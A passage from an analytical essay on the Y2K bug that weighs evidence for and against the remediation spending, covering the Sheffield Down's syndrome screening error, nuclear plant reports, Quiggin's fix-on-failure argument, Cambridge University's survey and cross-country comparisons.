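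Staff had noticed that the results looked odd but attributed this to a different mixture of patients. The inquiry blamed overconfidence after years of good service. Thomas says the error was discovered when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome, whereas the Independent's report on the inquiry says a routine audit found it. The audit is more likely, because women had the test between the 14th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, and even those tested in early January would barely have reached full term by 24 May.

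The Sheffield case shows that an unrepaired date fault could do grave harm in a system that nobody would have called national infrastructure. It also shows a limit of the catastrophe scenarios, because the computer kept running and produced plausible numbers for more than four months. No other British hospital used the software for this purpose, so the harm stayed within one screening service.

The US military suffered the most serious known failure at the rollover itself, losing the ability to process data from intelligence satellites at midnight Greenwich Mean Time. Thomas, drawing on an online forum about computer risks, writes that a faulty Y2K repair caused the failure, that the loss was total for two and a half hours, and that only a trickle of data came from five satellites for several days afterwards. The Senate committee's list confirms that the ground station failed shortly after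 midnight but does not give this cause. If a repair was to blame, the case shows that the system was sensitive to dates, but not how much damage the original fault would have done.

Repairs and tests caused trouble elsewhere too. At Indian Point 2, a nuclear reactor in New York State, staff assessing the plant computer for Y2K mistakenly disabled an alarm in March 1999. The alarm warned operators when the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power, were out of line. It stayed off until October. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) wrote to a congressman that operators had logged the rod positions themselves and that the mistake had affected no safety system. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency telephone system broke down during a round of Y2K testing on 29 December. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, one of the main lessons of Y2K was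 the reminder that fixes are themselves prone to error. A fair estimate of what remediation prevented would have to subtract the failures it caused.

Nobody knows how many systems failed. The Senate Special Committee knew of hundreds of problems but expected most never to become public, because companies and governments had no reason to report them. On the Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Surveys suggested that about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain had some kind of computer failure. By contrast, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *IYCC Conference Call (5)* records that Japan required institutions in even its remotest regions to report every glitch that might be related to Y2K. The long list of Japanese failures may therefore reflect thorough reporting more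 than poor preparation.

### The claim of fifteen reactor shutdowns

Thomas's list of failures includes a report that 15 nuclear reactors shut down in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. This would be alarming if true, but his source was an online news item that had since disappeared.

American records contradict the claim for the United States. On 1 January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *All Nuclear Facilities in the United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000) announced that all 103 operating plants had come through safely. EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying that no problem had disrupted any plant's performance. Ninety-nine of the reactors were running as the year began. At least seven reported glitches, all in computers that supported plant operations but did not control them, and staff fixed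 most of the glitches by restarting the system. A power plant in Wisconsin did shut down briefly, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Y2K central reports only minor problems* (1999), but the US energy secretary described it only as an electric plant.

The evidence for the other three countries comes from press reports and the Senate committee's list, so it is weaker than a regulator's record. It doesn't include a full shutdown either. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000) reports that Japan confirmed six minor faults at its nuclear plants, three of which affected operations but not safety. The Senate list mentions trouble with non-critical computers at two Spanish stations and a system failure in Ukraine that cut a plant's output by 45 per cent. Seven American reactors, two Spanish stations and six Japanese faults add up to 15, so someone may have turned a count of glitches into a count of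 shutdowns, though this is a guess. Either way, the claim should not be part of the case for the repairs.

The American records also do not prove that the repairs averted a nuclear accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues Report Confirming No Y2K Problems Affecting Safety Systems* (September 1999) stated, after on-site inspections, that no Y2K problem at any plant affected the systems needed for a safe shutdown. GAO, however, said that the plants had resolved such problems. This leaves open how many there had been and how dangerous they were.

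### Many failures at once

Even if most date faults were minor, many of them on the same day could have been serious. Suppose 50 of a company's computer systems each contain a date fault, and its repair team needs three working days to fix each one. If the failures are spread evenly over a year of 250 working days, one occurs every five working days and the team keeps up. If all 50 systems fail on the first working day of January, the team finishes the last repair after 150 working days, or about seven months. The company also cannot hire extra programmers as it would after an ordinary breakdown, because other companies need them at the same time.

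Backup equipment gives little protection against such failures. Engineers install a second controller in case the first one breaks, but if both have the same design and the same date, both can fail together. The Cooperation Center made this point in the 1999 advisory that Thomas quotes, using the example of the aluminium plant that the leap-year error shut down in 1996. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the shutdown in time to override their controllers by hand, which saved millions of dollars. The advisory places the first plant in Western Australia in one sentence and in New Zealand in another, so its details may be unreliable.

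A small number of systems did fail together at the rollover. Systems that warn of sudden changes in wind near the ground failed at six American airports, including Denver, Atlanta and Chicago O'Hare. About ten minutes after midnight, weather displays failed at 16 stations that provide information to pilots. Specialists restarted the wind systems at each airport, and the last was working normally in just over two hours. They could do this because only a few systems had failed and the airports had staff to deal with them. The Senate Special Committee notes that many organisations had put extra people on standby or switched to manual operation during the rollover. The federal emergency agency FEMA alone used about 800 employees. This readiness was part of the Y2K effort, and without it even easy repairs would have taken longer.

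People often combined the argument about overloaded repair staff with the fear of a cascade, in which one failure brings down other systems that depend on it. An article in The Conversation describes how individual failures might have spread until power grids, telephone networks and financial systems stopped. The evidence for such a cascade is poor. Thomas himself accepts that systems depended on each other less tightly than people had feared, though he also credits the large companies at the centre of the major supply chains for repairing their systems early. The Cooperation Center found that operators of power and telephone networks dealt with their Y2K problems without interrupting service.

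By the end of 1999, the experts still disagreed about how likely long power failures were. The E-Commerce Times reported before the rollover that the Center itself expected the combined effect of the errors to be "moderate". The Center's reasons were the repairs, the limited use of digital controls in most infrastructure, and the general resilience of society. The last two would have helped even without remediation.

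Thousands of unconnected companies can have the same fault on the same day, so repair staff can be overloaded even if no failure spreads from one system to another. But the argument depends on how many systems would have failed together and how long each would have taken to fix, and the tests measured neither. Chrysler came closest by testing a whole plant at once. Nobody could test what would happen if every car manufacturer, and all their suppliers and banks, had the same trouble in the same week.

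The timing of the failures weakens the argument somewhat, because they would not all have come at once. Gartner, in a projection that the Senate committee reprinted, expected only some of them at the rollover, with a peak in mid-2000 and some problems continuing into 2003. Programs that work with future dates would have failed before the rollover, and those that run at the end of a quarter or a year would have failed after it. Repair teams would have had some time between failures, although monthly payroll and billing systems would have had problems by the end of January.

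It is harder to judge how long failures would have taken to repair. One practitioner interviewed for CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* thought about 70 per cent of the concern had been unfounded, and could not recall a Y2K problem that took more than five minutes to fix. He still credited earlier work for the quiet day. The faults that remained in January 2000, after years of searching, were not a fair sample of those that programmers had removed. A company repairing its accounts in an emergency would also have had to skip much of the testing, normally the largest part of the work, and risk adding new errors.

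Overload is therefore most plausible for payroll, billing and payments, where faults were common and programmers were scarce. It is much less plausible for electricity or water, where dangerous faults were rare and operators were used to working around broken equipment. A firmer answer would need records of what each repair corrected and how soon the fault would have caused a failure. According to a study of the US Air Force's Y2K work, published by the National Academies, researchers did surprisingly little analysis after 1 January 2000. The lack of catastrophe may have discouraged them, according to the study, because many people had already decided that Y2K was a hoax.

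## The case that most of the spending was unnecessary

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, was among those who forecast a quiet rollover because they thought few date faults would do serious harm. He said so in Australian newspaper columns during 1999. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) gives the fullest version of the case. In it, he argues that organisations wasted most of the money they spent specifically on Y2K and should have relied mainly on "fix on failure", which means repairing a system only after it has gone wrong.

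Quiggin accepts that old mainframe programs, notably in finance, were vulnerable to the Y2K bug, and that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems. He would have watched most systems and vigorously repaired "a few mission-critical systems requiring continuous real-time availability", by which he means systems that a business cannot run without and that must respond to new data all the time, such as an aeroplane's navigation system. He therefore disagrees with defenders of the repairs mainly about how many systems needed repair in advance.

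### Why most repairs could have waited

Quiggin points out that software has always contained errors and that organisations had learned to work around them. Where designers could not tolerate a failure, they added independent backup controls or made the equipment fail safely, as with a level-crossing barrier that drops when it loses power. Date calculations were notoriously error-prone, so a competent designer would not have let anything vital depend on them. He writes that programmers must have mishandled leap years since the 1960s, yet nobody had found the results worth reporting. The aluminium plant that shut down on the last day of 1996 is a counterexample, though perhaps a rare one.

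He makes a similar argument about embedded systems. A device that needed the correct date to work would fail as soon as someone changed its battery and the clock reset. Embedded devices were therefore unlikely to stop at the rollover. Kraft's test fits this argument, although its three faulty controllers were exceptions.

Quiggin also argued that failures in 2000 could be predicted from those in 1999. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004), a working paper that preceded the article, cites Gartner's forecast that 35 per cent of failures would occur in 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and 55 per cent during the rest of 2000. This implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. By late 1999 many organisations, some of them poorly prepared, had entered their 2000 financial year, and Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed. His best estimate for 2000 was therefore zero, even without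 further repairs. He had written in a 1999 column that "twice zero is still zero", and he quoted the line in a comment signed John Q under his 2006 blog post *The misallocation of scepticism*.

The arithmetic overstates the case. If failures occur independently and three are expected in a year, there is still a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. On Gartner's proportions, a year without critical failures is therefore compatible with an expected five or six in the next. Five or six would still be far from a catastrophe, so Quiggin's conclusion mostly holds. A more serious problem is that many of the systems due to fail in 1999 had already been repaired. Dave Heasman, who commented on the 2006 post, had worked on a system for booking newspaper advertisements. He wrote that without the repair, the Daily Mirror could not have sold space in 1999 for advertisements to appear in 2000.

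Quiggin's post-rollover evidence comes from the final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. Surveys before the rollover had found that over 70 per cent of companies had already had Y2K glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. The Council concluded that companies could fix most Y2K problems without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin infers that most small businesses had used fix on failure successfully and that large organisations could have done the same with most of their systems. Twenty-five years after the rollover, he wrote in *Y2K* that the Council itself had judged fix on failure the right approach for small businesses, but the passage from its report that he quoted in 2005 contains no such judgement.

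Some people who did the repairs agreed with him about the typical fault. Nathan Williams, another commenter in 2006, worked for eight months of 1999 at a company that checked software for Y2K errors. He saw about 10,000 separate date faults, mostly in large business and financial programs. Most would not have crashed a computer, and he came to regard them as "just noise" among all the other errors in software.

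### What Cambridge University found

The best evidence for the critics comes from Ross Anderson, who had expected worse. He taught computer security at Cambridge and joined the university's Y2K committee when it formed in early 1998. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), dated three weeks before the rollover, describes what the university found. With 7,000 staff and more than 150 largely independent departments, institutes and colleges, Cambridge resembled a large collection of small and medium-sized businesses. The colleges worked much like hotels, medical departments treated patients, scientists ran particle accelerators and gas turbines, and one unit took aerial photographs.

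Each department listed its systems, identified the critical ones, and then tested them or asked the supplier. Most systems were sound. Anderson sorted the rest into five groups:

1. Systems, mostly PCs, that would work again once someone typed in the correct date.
2. Systems whose failure did not matter to their users. A 24-hour heart recorder would put the wrong date on its tape, but staff normally interpreted the tape at once and filed only their report.
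3. Instruments that researchers had built themselves, where a late repair would inconvenience nobody else.
4. Systems that would have failed without a patch, a software change that repairs a flaw, but for which the supplier had delivered one in time. All the affected major equipment, such as magnetic resonance scanners, belonged here.
5. Systems that nobody could patch and that the university replaced, including several radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms.

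No system in the last group would have caused a catastrophe if the university had overlooked it until January. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary one in half an hour. The most worrying case was accounting. A project to replace the central system had run late, which left several departments with faulty software of their own. They could run one copy of the software for orders placed before mid-December and another for new orders, or go back to paper. Anderson's laboratory wrote only 200 to 300 cheques a month.

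Anderson concluded that small firms faced little direct risk because most could return to manual accounting overnight. He thought an owner who had done nothing had "probably acted quite rationally", except in the minority of firms that depended on one vital machine or one large customer. He also thought most of the university's effort had been wasted, but much of the waste came from writing to suppliers, who replied with assurances that lawyers had made worthless. Hundreds of hospitals and medical schools were writing to the same manufacturers because Britain's Medical Devices Agency had refused to set up a clearing house for the answers. A shared list would have saved that work without leaving any equipment unrepaired.

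Anderson writes that Cambridge would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing, but the patched scanners limit that conclusion. The university's suppliers had done a great deal, probably because their customers would otherwise have sued them. A small firm could safely wait partly because somebody else had paid for the repair. The survey also gives no count of the systems examined, and it covers only one university, which employed leading computer scientists.

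Anderson's forecast held up well. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5 per cent, lesser disruption within Britain at 15 per cent, indirect damage from business failures abroad at 60 per cent and no measurable economic damage at only 20 per cent. After seeing the survey, he wrote that many things might break but few would matter much. This was still slightly too gloomy, since he allowed for the collapse of a well-known shop chain or two and months of mildly disrupted air travel. Anderson's web page *The Millennium Bug*, written after the rollover, reports a small test of his own advice. His laboratory had done little to prepare its varied collection of machines, and the only apparent failure was in the program that kept usage accounts for its supercomputer.

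The university spent under £200,000 in total, less than 0.07 per cent of its annual turnover, according to the same page. Anderson invited other organisations to explain why they had needed so much more.

The Australian Treasury's advice also emphasized workarounds like those at Cambridge. In March 1999 the foreign affairs department warned the cabinet that up to half of the world's governments and companies could suffer at least one mission-critical failure. The Treasury called this warning "overly pessimistic", according to cabinet papers reported by The Canberra Times. It argued that Y2K, unlike most economic shocks, had a precisely known date, so firms had time to arrange other ways to keep producing until they fixed the problem. It saw a loss of business and consumer confidence as the greatest immediate threat. Economists at the U.S. Department of Commerce likewise expected Y2K to change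 the timing of some purchases and investment but to have no lasting effect on total output.

Michael Sullivan, an IT manager who commented on Quiggin's 2006 post, had prepared his small company in much this way. He bought a couple of books, spent about a day checking the critical systems and filled the stockroom before the new year. The Treasury's advice was therefore cheap to follow, but it worked best for firms that could hold stock or do a computer's job by hand for a while, and a bank with millions of accounts could do neither.

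### Blame, liability and professional interests

Few large organisations in Britain, Australia and the United States openly chose to wait, even if waiting was often the better choice. Quiggin argues that this was because the people who made the decision faced unequal risks. A manager who recommended fix on failure would get modest credit for saving money, but would take the blame for any serious breakdown in January, even one with another cause. A manager who recommended repairing everything was safe either way, because a quiet January could always be taken as proof that the repairs had worked.

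The threat of lawsuits made the imbalance worse. Quiggin argues that American juries have little sympathy for a company that knowingly accepted a small risk. Y2K was easy to explain to a jury, and most software could be completely repaired, so he thought that anyone harmed by an unrepaired system was virtually certain to win in court. He found no lawsuits over excessive spending. Everyone would have benefited from more scepticism, but a sceptic who turned out to be wrong would have faced the consequences personally.

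Consultants and computer suppliers gained from the work. In 2006 Quiggin complained of "consultants with an axe to grind", but his article describes them as only amplifying and exploiting a concern that already existed. Anderson had seen such selling before, when computer manufacturers sponsored papers claiming that an average firm could not survive for long without its computers. Then, in the early 1990s, an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate in London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms, and there were no reports of any going out of business.

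IT departments also had something to gain. Tony Healy, who commented on the 2006 post, argued that Y2K gave IT managers "fantastic leverage" to win approval for new projects and equipment, so they had little reason to question it. Anderson's survey contains direct evidence of this, as some departments asked to replace PC models that others said needed only to have a new date set, and one wanted a new microwave oven for its staffroom.

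Doubters got little encouragement. In mid-1998, one IT manager told senior colleagues that they were overspending. He told Computerworld, in *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*, that he was "promptly called on the carpet" and went back to writing contingency plans. Anderson's earlier warnings had received massive coverage, but when he tried to publicise his findings, the university's press release to more than 400 organisations led to only four radio interviews.

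These incentives explain how companies could have overspent, but not by how much. For years, managers had an equally strong incentive to spend nothing. ESJ's *Sooner or Later, It Adds up to Real Money* (1998) reports IDC's finding that companies were trying to solve the problem at minimum cost by postponing other work. IDC projected total Y2K spending of about $300 billion from 1995 to 2001, or 3 per cent of all spending on information technology. A company could have tried to minimise its spending and still overspent if it put off the inventory until 1998 and then had too little time to separate the important systems from the rest.

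Some spending that looks excessive to an engineer made sense to the company. The electricity supplier Northern States Power spent $24 million and had no significant glitches. Its vice-president of finance said the company's public image was worth more than it had spent (Hoffman and King 2000, *Execs back Y2K spending all the way*). Hoffman and King interviewed about a dozen executives and IT professionals, and all of them denied that American companies had overspent, as one would expect from people who had approved or managed the spending.

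### Estimates of the waste

Quiggin's longest-standing complaint is that nobody checked whether the spending was necessary. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and the 17-page official report did not compare costs and benefits. In 2006 he said he had looked in vain for a study that took systems with the fault, set their clocks to 1 January 2000, and recorded what proportion failed and how badly. Other readers replied that companies would never have opened their code to researchers and that their systems differed too much for a general answer. One said that computing journals had published such studies, but did not name any. When Quiggin restated his case twenty-five years after the rollover, he still found "almost no serious peer-reviewed research" on the danger or on the costs and benefits of different responses.

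The existing academic work mostly addresses other questions. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, ask why governments and companies acted so swiftly on Y2K when they routinely oppose precautions against environmental dangers. *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology* (Management Science, 2006) addresses the charge that companies overspent, and proposes that the upgrades may have prepared them for new kinds of online business. Even if they did, that would not show how many failures the repairs prevented. The lack of a proper study also weakens Quiggin's own position, because without one he cannot show that organisations wasted most of the money.

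In January 2000 IDC estimated that the world had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion, including $31 billion to $41 billion in the United States. Computerworld reported that the worldwide figure consisted of $40 billion to $50 billion for excessive repairs, $19.9 billion for contingency planning and $6.5 billion for extra staff over the new year. IDC had interviewed 10,000 companies in 17 countries, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug 'hype tax', claim researchers*. Barton's *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers* adds that IDC also used statistics on the computerisation of 52 countries and its analysts' views on what had happened in more than 40.

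IDC's estimate rests on a comparison with countries that had prepared less, such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, objected that those economies depended much less on technology. The press reports do not explain how IDC converted the comparison into dollars. The figure is therefore one research firm's rough judgement and is less precise than it looks.

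Leon Kappelman, a Y2K expert at the University of North Texas, argued that Y2K work had been less wasteful than normal IT projects. About a quarter of all IT projects deliver nothing, he wrote, and a quarter of IDC's estimate of worldwide Y2K spending would be almost $71 billion, while IDC put overspending at only $41 billion. But he was comparing American overspending with worldwide spending. IDC's figure for worldwide overspending is between 23 and 27 per cent of the total, about the same as his normal rate. It also falls well short of Quiggin's claim, since by IDC's estimates about three-quarters of the money was not wasted.

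The effort as a whole may have been justified even if some of the money was wasted. The technology writer Robert Cringely guesses in The Irish Times' *Y2K* that about half the money achieved nothing, but he still thinks it was worth spending.

### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows when each policy is cheaper. Let *c* be the cost of checking one system, *p* the chance that it has a serious fault, *r* the cost of a planned repair and *L* the full cost of a failure, including the emergency repair. Repair in advance costs *c* + *pr* per system on average, and fix on failure costs *pL*. Repair in advance is cheaper when

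*p*(*L* − *r*) > *c*.

The amounts that follow are illustrative. A company has 100 systems, each of which costs £2,000 to check. Five have a serious fault, and each planned repair costs £5,000. Repairing in advance therefore costs £200,000 for the checks and £25,000 for the repairs, or £225,000 in all.

Suppose instead that the company waits and the five systems fail at different times of the year. Each emergency repair costs £8,000 and takes three days, and each day without the system costs £4,000 in lost business. One failure costs £20,000, and all five cost £100,000. Fix on failure saves more than half the money because the company does not pay to check 95 sound systems.

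If all five systems fail on the same morning and there is only one repair team, the team finishes the first system after 3 days, the second after 6 and the last after 15. The systems are down for a combined 45 days, which costs the company £180,000. Because programmers are scarce, the price of each emergency repair doubles to £16,000. The total rises to £260,000, so repairing the systems in advance is now cheaper.

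| Illustrative case | Repair in advance | Fix on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 systems fail at different times | £225,000 | £100,000 |
| 5 of 100 fail on the same day | £225,000 | £260,000 |
| 10 of 100 fail on the same day | £250,000 | £820,000 |
| 1 medical system with a 5% chance of a fault that does £2 million of harm | £2,250 | £100,000 |

Doubling the number of simultaneous failures roughly triples the cost, because each extra system also has to wait for those ahead of it. Quiggin's case therefore depends heavily on his argument about timing. If Gartner was right that only a tenth of failures would come on 1 January, most companies' situations were closer to the first row than the third.

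The last row assumes that checking and planned repair cost the same as before. On those figures, a check would be worthwhile even if the chance of a fault were only about 0.1 per cent. However, the £2 million is a crude measure of the harm, since no payment can reverse an injury or a death.

The formula also shows why people could agree on the low fault rate but disagree about whether checks were worthwhile. At Kraft's rate of one fault in 280, checks at £2,000 each would pay for themselves only if a failure cost more than about £565,000. A factory could plausibly lose that much if it had to destroy a large batch of food, but an office could not lose that much from a faulty fax machine.

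### Errors that cannot wait

The main reply to Quiggin is that medical and safety errors cannot wait to be fixed, whereas a company that sends out a wrong bill can apologise and send another. A commenter on his anniversary post gave the example of tax on investment gains, which banks would have miscalculated if their software confused long-term and short-term holdings. Quiggin answered that such calculations go wrong all the time and that people mostly correct them afterwards. He wrote that spending vast amounts to remove one error among many was a mistake.

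Another commenter had written software for medical laboratories in the late 1990s and found Y2K faults that would have affected companies testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Blood samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so a laboratory that stops for a few days cannot simply catch up. If all its blood-testing instruments failed together, patients could suffer serious harm. Quiggin replied that this supported his view, because he had always made an exception for mission-critical systems that needed correct dates. He objected to the burden on everyone else. He had sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, and the official advice there included checking the microwave ovens.

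That is a fair defence, but the exception in his 2005 article is too narrow. It covers only systems that must be available continuously, but other systems can also be dangerous. The Sheffield screening program could have stopped for a day without much harm, but it did damage because it kept running and producing wrong results. Fix on failure works only if someone notices the failure, and a wrong but plausible number is much harder to notice than a locked door or a dead screen.

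A better exception would cover any system whose errors could do irreversible harm before anyone discovered them. Organisations could still fix most office software only after it failed, so much of Quiggin's case stands. But to apply the exception, an organisation would first have to list its systems and find out what each one did with dates, so it could not save money by skipping that work.

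## What countries and firms that did little can show

Some countries did almost nothing about Y2K and came to no harm. Quiggin, in *Mini Y2K on the way*, called this "clear evidence" that people had overstated the risks. If he is right, the missing cost-benefit study matters little, because these countries' experience already shows what happened without the repairs. The usual examples are Italy, Russia, South Korea and the many small firms that waited. Defenders of the repairs agree that these countries and firms had few failures, but attribute this to lower dependence on computers and to help from those who had started earlier.

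### How little the late starters did

The Italian government started very late. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001), which draws on a January 2000 conference of Y2K managers, reports that Italy did not appoint a coordinator until late 1998. For several months the coordinator had no office, staff or budget, and the first government-wide meeting took place in August or September 1999.

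Yet when he began checking with the main utilities, they told him "It's been fixed." According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been working with the utilities and other important businesses to protect their own operations, and nobody had told the government. Italy also spent an estimated $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999. It is therefore not an example of a country that did little, even though its government was inactive.

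In Russia and Ukraine, the faults affected the computers that monitored nuclear reactors. Western governments learned in the spring of 1999 that these computers were not ready for 2000. Without repairs, operators would have had to shut the reactors down. A reactor core stays hot for months after a shutdown, and the pumps that cool it need electricity. According to Umpleby, the fossil-fuel plants could not supply both the pumps and the population. By his account, Russia planned to supply the pumps first, which would have left people short of power in winter.

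American and European organisations then helped local engineers repair the essential equipment. The automatic controls of the fossil-fuel plants also had date faults, but operators ran those plants by hand. We therefore can't use Russia to judge what happens without repairs.

Thomas lists two failures in South Korea: about 900 families lost their heating, and a provincial court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. Neither Thomas nor the International Y2K Cooperation Center's summary of its final report gives a figure for South Korean spending, so the country is weak evidence for either side.

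Many small firms did little to prepare, and most of them managed. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000 in Britain, wrote in *Y2K aftermath* (2000) that many were finding they could write invoices by hand while they repaired a faulty invoicing program. John Koskinen of the President's Council acknowledged that many people had made ad hoc repairs at the last minute and come through well, but he added in the US Department of State's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that organisations with millions of lines of code could not have done the same.

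### Forecasts and travel warnings

Outsiders had expected much worse. Nextgov's *Y2K global warning* (1999) reported that Russia, China, Japan and Italy topped a State Department list of 53 countries where power, water or telephone services might become unstable. The Irish Times' *Italians unfazed by forecasts of millennium bug Armageddon* cited the Washington Post's view that only "divine providence" stood between Italy and chaos. When the Cooperation Center forecast only limited disruption, an analyst quoted in Computerworld's *Report Y2K glitches likely impact limited* called it "ridiculous" that Italy and Spain should suddenly be ready.

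US embassies judged that about half of 161 countries faced a medium or high risk of failures in telecommunications, energy or transport. Williams-Bridgers (1999), the State Department's inspector general, summarised their assessments for the Senate in *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*. Government Executive (1999) noted that the Department published advice on 196 countries on 14 September 1999 but issued no travel warnings. Britain was already advising its citizens to stay away from Ukraine.

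At the end of October, the U.S. State Department urged Americans to put off travel to Russia and allowed nonessential embassy staff and families to leave. It also issued warnings for Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova. The severe winters in these countries were part of the reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Worries U.S. Embassy Staff in Moscow*. Some companies also took precautions. HPCwire (1999) reported that the grain shipper Cargill had told South Africa it planned to avoid trading there from mid-December to mid-January.

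These forecasts often rested on poor information. Williams-Bridgers reviewed 29 of the Department's country sheets and found 16 too vague to help a traveller decide. She called the sheet on Italy "largely boilerplate". The one on Indonesia warned of long power cuts in Jakarta, although power industry officials had told her staff in August about extensive repairs and nearly 80 per cent spare generating capacity.

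In the autumn, American embassies got better information by asking multinational companies what they expected. The companies depended on the same local utilities and had been working with them, so they were not very worried. By November, Umpleby writes, the US government had reason to expect few significant disruptions anywhere. It decided not to evacuate its citizens or send large stocks of supplies abroad. The travel warnings were therefore a poor guide to what the best-informed people believed by the end of the year.

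Forecasts of Y2K trouble combined a guess about how much harm the fault could do with a guess about how much of it people would leave unrepaired. January 2000 was quiet, so at least one of those guesses was too pessimistic, but the outcome doesn't show which one.

### Fewer computers and outside help

Date faults could not disrupt systems that ran without computers. Koskinen told the US Department of State that most developing countries ran their power and telephone systems with analogue equipment, which has gauges instead of digital readouts and does not process dates. The process controls in most Saudi desalination plants were analogue, and some were nearly 30 years old. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* reports that people in Paraguay ran the water and electricity systems largely by hand. Volodymyr Horbulin, Ukraine's national security chief, made the same point about his country in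 The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Dismisses West's Y2K Jitters*.

This explains Paraguay well and Ukraine in part, though the Ukrainian reactors had digital monitoring. It poorly explains why Italy had few problems in January, because Italy was an advanced industrial country with plenty of vulnerable equipment.

The most likely explanation for the few failures in countries that did little is that foreign companies and suppliers had done much of the work. Large corporations repaired their plants abroad as they did at home, then helped the local suppliers they depended on. Shell, for example, ran technical training seminars and published information on vulnerable systems. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that forecasters had underestimated the influence of these companies.

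The small number of control system manufacturers also helped countries that did little. Power networks, pipelines and chemical plants use supervisory control systems, known as SCADA, to balance the load across their equipment. According to Umpleby, only six to eight manufacturers made them. A correction from one manufacturer could therefore protect plants in dozens of countries, including those whose governments had not yet met to discuss Y2K.

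Rich countries also gave more than $100 million in direct aid for Y2K projects in poorer ones, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. These sums were small compared with total worldwide spending, but countries with little digital equipment didn't need much, and the aid came with advice from people who already knew where to look for Y2K problems.

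### Cheaper repairs for those who waited

Late starters could also pay less for the same work. In 1996 people expected to pay $1 to $2 to repair each line of mainframe code, and they thought a shortage of programmers would push the price above $4 by 1998. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents. Repairing an accounting program of 300,000 lines would have cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the 1996 price, but $9,000 at three cents a line.

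The saving on a whole project was smaller, because these prices cover only code repair. A company still had to find and test its programs, although the Center writes that new code-checking tools also made testing faster in 1999.

Late starters probably gained as much from what early starters had learned about embedded systems as they did from the tools. Koskinen's favourite example was the lift. Two or three years before the rollover, engineers assumed that lifts were at risk, and it took about a year of testing to find that they generally were not. A company that started in 1999 could skip them. In mid-1999, the American chemical industry's association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure that listed the systems at risk in a chemical plant and explained how to fix them.

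Some late starters set their computers' clocks back to an earlier year instead of repairing their systems. According to the Senate committee, most fixes outside the United States were clock rollbacks of this kind. A clock set to 1972 does not reach 00 for another 28 years. The method costs almost nothing, but every date that the computer records or exchanges is wrong unless another program corrects it. The committee expected these systems to need permanent repairs later, so a country could look ready in January 2000 and still have to pay for most of its repairs.

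Still, not everyone could have waited. The tools were cheap in 1999 because earlier customers had paid to develop them. Koskinen thought that if everybody had waited until early 1999, the large banks would never have finished. The US government had started coordinated work in 1995 and was still repairing systems in the middle of 1999.

### Failures that nobody reported

The record of failures is incomplete, especially outside the United States. News outlets reported incidents in many countries that officially reported none. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, when Japan's coordinator said his country had to report every glitch, the Center's director replied that most other countries had perhaps passed on only serious ones. The American coordination centre also set a reporting threshold so that minor failures would not overwhelm it, and staff fixed most problems so quickly that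 very few reached that threshold.

Participants at the conference Umpleby attended heard that 80 per cent of known failures had been insignificant, 16 per cent had briefly interrupted a service and 4 per cent had significantly interrupted one. If people mainly failed to report insignificant failures, the true share of serious ones was lower.

Unreported failures can explain why Italy's list of glitches is short, but not why Italy had no blackout, which millions of people would have noticed. A company can hide a payroll error or a wrong invoice much more easily, so comparing countries gives better evidence about the danger to power and telephones than about the damage to business software.

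Lucky timing may also have hidden some equipment failures. Organisations had switched off many machines for the night, and according to one report, electricity consumption on New Year's Eve was only a third of normal. Umpleby writes that some power equipment did fail, but that other plants could easily make up the loss.

### The possibility that the danger was small

The help that late starters received is also compatible with Quiggin's view. Engineers told them to ignore lifts because lifts were safe, and a country could catch up in a few months partly because it had few dangerous faults to find.

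Guenier argues, without comparing countries, that the danger may have been small. Large computer projects normally run late and miss things, so he found it hard to believe that every organisation in the developed world had finished on time and overlooked nothing significant. Yet there were few major problems. "So, perhaps the bug wasn't as big a threat as it seemed", he concluded, and perhaps companies had spent too much.

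This argument carries weight because Guenier had spent years urging companies to act and had good reason to claim success. It is strongest where many organisations used the same systems. If one overlooked fault in a thousand could have stopped a power station, some power station should have stopped. The argument is weaker for large financial systems, which their owners had spent the longest checking for faults and had tested most. Guenier still thought the companies that did little and escaped trouble had been lucky, like someone whose uninsured house does not burn down.

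### The spending index

Critics of the spending suggested that the United States could have spent less, since Italy and Venezuela had spent far less and also had a quiet January. The Cooperation Center replied that the countries with the biggest bills had the most computers to repair. To show this, it constructed a "Y2K Spending Index", which divided IDC's estimate of a country's public and private spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines in 1997. It used telephone lines because it had no reliable count of computers in each country. Thomas reproduces the figures for three countries.

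| Country | Y2K spending, 1999 | Telephone lines, 1997 | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | about $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | about $38 |

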